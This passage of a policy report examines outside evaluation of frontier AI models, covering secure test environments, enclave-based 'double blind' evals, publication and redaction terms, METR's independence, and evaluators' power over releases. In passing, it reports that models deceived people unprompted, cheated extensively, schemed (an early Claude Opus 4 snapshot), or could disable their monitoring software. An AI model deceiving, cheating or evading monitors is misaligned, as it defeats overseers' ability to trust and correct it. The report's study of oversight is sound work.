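Whoever runs a test is best placed to contain it, although developers remain responsible for how they train their models, and Mythos 5 deceived people without being instructed to. The Australian Signals Directorate takes this view in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which advises organisations that test AI for hacking ability to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also advises them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Developers face the same problem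 in their own work. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training after a series of incidents.

### Secure rooms and developer-hosted tools

Developers can give evaluators deeper access by letting them study secrets in a controlled environment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes "clean rooms", which are isolated digital environments for studying sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see the information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. The US centre's classified testing follows a similar principle.

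A clean room can stop evaluators from taking files away, but it cannot stop them from remembering a training method. Evaluators may also have to work without their usual software. If they cannot take transcripts out, they will find it harder to compare the model with a competitor's or to have a colleague check the findings later.

A developer can instead host the tools and let evaluators use them remotely. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this could also give evaluators secure access to information such as training data. For example, evaluators now have to ask the developer whether the training data contains copies of their test problems. With remote access, they could search the data themselves and receive only the number of matches. The developer would have to build and maintain the search tool, and would see the test problems unless it added a way to hide them.

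### Protected computing

Secure enclaves can hide the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud server and loads software that both sides have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer put in the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint is the one it expects.
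3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip keeps everything in memory encrypted, so the company that runs the server cannot read it.
4. Both sides approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it and releases only the agreed results.

Either side may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave can then limit the hidden code to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out.

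AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had seen before. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. In an earlier trial in 2024, the UK AISI and Anthropic used only five sample questions and GPT-2, an old model with public weights, so neither side risked much.

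The Gemini test still required trust. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so AVERI was trying to hide its questions from the company whose servers it was using. Google's services also checked the fingerprint, and some of Google's code was too difficult to open to inspection or limit to the approved list. AVERI knew about the problem with the code and accepted the arrangement, which still protected it better than sending readable questions through an API would have.

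Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the method's extra computation at less than 5 percent. Legal agreements, code review and coordination took more effort. Because both sides approve the code in advance, the method suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation in which each answer prompts a new test.

Model size is another obstacle. The test used one NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the connections between the chips would need protection too. But parts of the technology are already in commercial use. Microsoft offers a service that runs language models in protected hardware, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices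 that could also prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

### Whether security justifies shallow access

Some risks clearly grow with deeper access. An evaluator who has a copy of the weights could lose it, and one who sees the model's architecture could describe it to a competitor. An evaluator who is allowed to change the model might tamper with it, but this would affect customers only if the altered version replaced the one they use. The developer can prevent that by giving the evaluator a separate copy on the developer's own servers and deleting it afterwards.

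Jailbreaks, distillation and stolen logins are already possible with ordinary access. The risk from logins depends largely on how many people have them. Suppose 50 outside accounts each have a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, independently of one another. The chance of losing at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

An additional account for an evaluator would add only about 0.6 percentage points. The account would matter much more if it could access the weights, which is a reason to limit what a single login can do.

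The depth of an evaluator's access also doesn't reliably indicate how much harm a criminal could do by stealing it. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a helpful-only model has black-box access, but a thief with that evaluator's key could get help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse to give. Access to the public version's output probabilities counts as deeper, but it would be useful mainly to a competitor.

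The incidents of 2026 show that developers cannot make outside testing secure just by limiting testers to shallow access. They do not prove that deep access is safe, because attackers have had few accounts with deeper access to steal. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations.

Security is therefore a strong reason to refuse an evaluator a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning or probes that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can limit, record and end the access. Developers can reasonably ask for good security in return for access, but a university group may not be able to afford the staff and consultants that METR has hired. If each developer sets its own security test, small evaluators will also have to pay for several assessments. A standard that all developers accept would make it easier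 for these evaluators to take part.

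## Publication rights, redactions and evaluators' independence

An evaluator that meets a developer's security rules still has to agree with the developer on what it can publish. METR accepted three different sets of publication terms from Anthropic alone between September and November 2026. Readers have to judge whether an evaluator would criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

### Who can change or block a report

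| Arrangement | Example | What the developer can change | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves the whole report | METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and its review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Anything, including whether the report appears | A report the developer accepted |
| Both sides agree a text | METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | The wording, but METR must accept the final version | A text both sides accepted |
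| Developer approves confidential facts only | METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Non-public facts | The conclusions, with gaps in the evidence |
| Developers get advance notice and approve confidential facts | The Frontier Risk Report on four companies (May 2026) | Non-public facts | The conclusions, with gaps in the evidence |
| Findings go only to a government | US tests of leading models since June 2026 | Unknown, because the terms are secret | Nothing, unless officials or the developer publish |
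| No agreement | METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models | Nothing | Whatever the evaluator chooses to publish |

A company that can veto reports can distort the public record without editing any of them. Suppose ten evaluators review a company's models and it blocks the two most damaging reports. Readers would see eight fairly favourable reports, each with an accurate note that the company had removed nothing from it. Confidentiality terms could stop the other two evaluators from disclosing that their reports exist.

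Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company's comments led only to minor changes, including clearer wording and an improvement to the method. A developer knows its own systems, so an evaluator has good reason to show it a draft even when the developer cannot block publication.

For Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft of the summary for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft, but METR approved the final text and could have refused to do so. Readers have only the final version, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a number or softened a warning.

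The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, "had no editorial control". Under such terms, a company could block disclosure of test results that proved its monitoring was weak. METR could still publish that conclusion, but it might look poorly supported.

When findings go only to a government, officials can still use them to warn banks or hospitals. But researchers cannot check the work, and voters cannot tell whether officials acted on the findings.

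### How readers can tell what is missing

Readers can take a redaction into account only if they know about it. METR stated in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that redactions had not affected its conclusions. Sato later listed the redactions on LessWrong: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August.

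By 2026 METR was putting a redaction statement at the top of its reports. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. In its November assessment of Anthropic, from which the company had removed most of the key evidence, METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

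These statements keep readers from mistaking a thin published argument for the evaluator's full case. They cannot show whether the missing evidence was strong.

METR has also examined the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 it read the small amount of text that Anthropic planned to remove from its sabotage report and said whether it thought the removal was appropriate. METR covered redactions again when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who has read both the full and redacted versions can object if a company uses confidentiality to hide something embarrassing.

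A reviewer with both versions can also catch misleading wording. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Its estimate of the speedup, just under two times, appeared only in the private version. METR, which had both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, according to Brinsa. In Anthropic's defence, the private version also said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

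### METR's conditions and OpenAI's

On 14 October 2026, METR published its conditions for working with developers. It wants to publish quickly and to be open about the scope of each project, any redactions and the limits of its work. It also wants its staff to be free to talk about agreed topics.

When the scope of an evaluation is public, other people can notice what the evaluator did not examine. Senator Blumenthal could criticise the dates OpenAI had set for the Hugging Face investigation because those limits were public. Evaluators' freedom to talk matters after publication, when journalists and other researchers ask questions that the report does not answer. An evaluator who has to clear each reply with the developer may respond too late to take part in the debate.

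Speed matters because developers replace their models often. METR published its review of Anthropic's research automation risks on 5 November, but the review's main finding concerned the models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

In return, METR lets the developer remove confidential facts. Accounts differ on how much the developer can remove. EconoTimes reports that the terms for embedded evaluators limit Anthropic's redactions to categories set in advance, but METR wrote in its November assessment that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". The categories may be broad enough to cover all non-public information, or the assessment may have begun under older terms, but in either case Anthropic had the final decision on the evidence.

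Under the general terms OpenAI has described for external testing, testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential material and factual accuracy. It also offers them payment or API credits, which do not depend on the results.

A developer has more power over a report if it must approve the report's accuracy than if it must approve only the release of confidential facts. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model tried to deceive its user, and the developer insists that the model was only confused. The developer could call the evaluator's claim a factual error and withhold approval until the evaluator changed it. Under the terms of METR's November assessment, the developer could remove any private transcript supporting the claim but would have to leave the conclusion.

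OpenAI approved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol even though it described the model's extensive cheating. The four embedded assessors that OpenAI signed up in November may have better terms than its ordinary testers.

### Money, free access and personal ties

METR relies on donations instead of payment from developers. According to METR, its funders include the UK AISI, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so companies cannot fund it indirectly through their staff.

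METR does accept free use of models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR could reduce this dependence by using donations to pay for access to released models, but that would leave less money for salaries and new tests. It would also not help with unreleased models, because developers choose who gets early access and could refuse METR at any price. Axios quoted Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying of developers that "you have to stay on their good side."

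Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

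METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but the person with the conflict may still do the work. After one team member got a job offer from Anthropic, their work at the company was reassigned, which protected readers better than disclosure would have.

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, Curi reports. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Other possible evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors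 would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have a reason to exaggerate faults and could learn valuable secrets.

### Gyges's argument

The writer SE Gyges made the most detailed case against METR in September 2026, days after Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators like bank supervisors. Gyges praises METR's professionalism but argues, for four reasons, that it cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

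One concern about independence is personal closeness. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic by that standard.

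Another concern is METR's size. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges believed that only a few worked directly on evaluations. Anthropic employs thousands of people. Gyges doubted that METR could even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it.

Gyges's financial argument has two parts. The first is that free tokens are worth money, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges therefore does not consider an evaluator independent if it accepts millions of dollars' worth of them. The second concerns Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research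 institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the money to reach METR but concedes this is unproven.

Gyges finally objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a professional auditor oversight powers that a court would enforce. Gyges adds that societies mostly reserve self-regulation for entertainment, as with film and video game ratings, and that film studios do not claim their products threaten human survival.

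The objection about METR's funding looks fairly weak. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million METR raised this year, it made up about 14 percent, and it came through an intermediary. How much METR's size matters depends on the job. Its website lists 27 technical staff, and the six people it sent to Anthropic were enough to produce a useful estimate of the pace of research. Those six could not have checked whether a company of thousands was keeping all its safety promises, which is closer to what Amodei proposed.

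The objections about personal ties and removal are harder to answer. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected how hard it fought some redactions in the Frontier Risk Report. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and would give readers stronger evidence than METR's own assurance.

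### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR (2026) publicly faulted Anthropic's case on automated research in May, and in November METR questioned whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the early warning threshold. These publications would be hard to explain if METR were simply protecting the company, because an evaluator anxious to please would probably have raised both points privately.

METR also kept its access after publishing the May criticism, and five months later it began to receive the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. At least one developer has therefore given a critic closer access, although Chan's warning may still hold for companies that care less about their reputation for safety.

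But in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and automated research reports, METR agreed with the company each time that the overall risk was low or very low. If the risk really was low, an honest evaluator and one biased toward the company would both have agreed, so the agreement is no evidence of METR's independence. METR's criticisms are better evidence, but they were mostly about weak arguments and imprecise claims, which a company can fix without delaying a product. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic publicly that a model is too dangerous to release.

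### Cotra's case for published evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that readers will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If a report contains the evidence and explains the methods, other scientists can form their own view and tell which evaluators are competent and tough. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

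Cotra also expects publication to help companies learn from each other's safety work. They mostly rely on public documents for this because they find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately with competitors. She expects published evidence to bring in outside scientists too, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Cotra thinks their involvement would change the balance between safety and speed.

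This partly answers Gyges, because a reader who can check a calculation has less need to know who the evaluator's friends are. The Hugging Face report came close to Cotra's ideal. It had a long account of the evidence and an appendix on methods, though the investigators did not publish their prompts or code. Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be "about as good as mine".

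This answer doesn't work for the November assessment of Anthropic, because most of the key evidence was redacted and readers had to rely on METR's judgement. That made Gyges's questions about personal ties and dependence much more important. Deep access can therefore make an evaluator both better informed and harder to check. A company with something to hide could give an evaluator a lot of secret evidence and then redact it.

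A published report also cannot include evidence that the evaluator never received. Although anyone could check the analysis in the Hugging Face report, nobody outside OpenAI could check what the agents did the following week. Cotra's approach protects readers better from an evaluator's poor judgement than from a developer's choice of which evidence to share.

### What an evaluator can do about a bad finding

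None of the terms that METR, the UK AISI or the US centre have made public includes a power to delay a release. If an evaluator discovers a week before launch that a model can disable the software that monitors it, the evaluator can only advise the developer to wait, unless the developer has promised otherwise in a private contract. The European Commission has a legal power to keep a model off the EU market, but that power does not extend to private evaluators such as METR.

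An evaluator might want to alert a government. METR has the contacts to do so because it works with the UK AISI and advises the European AI Office. But an NDA usually covers unreleased models, and California's whistleblower protections do not mention outside evaluators. Amodei's commitment would let embedded evaluators "report incidents", but it does not specify who would receive the reports. A clause allowing evaluators to tell a named official about an urgent danger would reveal few commercial secrets, because the official could also be bound to confidentiality.

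Evaluators can speak freely about incidents that are already public. METR took part in a congressional briefing on loss of control on 15 September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Two weeks later its president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in the industry. Congress learned more as a result, but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack.

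An evaluator's contract determines whether it can warn the public about something new. In November, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, so it could presumably have called the risk high even if Anthropic had redacted the reasons. Two weeks earlier, in METR's other review, Anthropic could have blocked such a warning. METR could refuse to sign a shared text such as the Mythos 5.1 summary, but readers might not notice that anything was missing, because METR does not report on every release.

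In September, OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for publicly reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts were good but insufficient because they depended on the companies' goodwill.

### Findings that changed a model or a release

Outside findings have often changed a developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that the British and American institutes found, some of them before launch. Outside advice can also improve a developer's own tests. METR reports that it made recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and later published them with OpenAI's response. Such advice is most valuable before release, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

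There is much less evidence that outsiders have stopped or delayed a launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for the further tests it had described as necessary, and a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had released Mythos 5 despite the UK AISI's findings.

Apollo Research came closest to stopping a release in 2025. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot of the model, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a version that it considered much improved in this respect. Developers rarely release such an early snapshot, so Apollo's advice may have affected the training more than the launch date.

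The public record may understate how much influence evaluators have, because a developer that postponed a launch by a week after a private warning would have little reason to announce it, and the evaluator might not be allowed to. Developers could correct this with little effort by stating in each system card what outside evaluators recommended before release and whether the company followed the advice.
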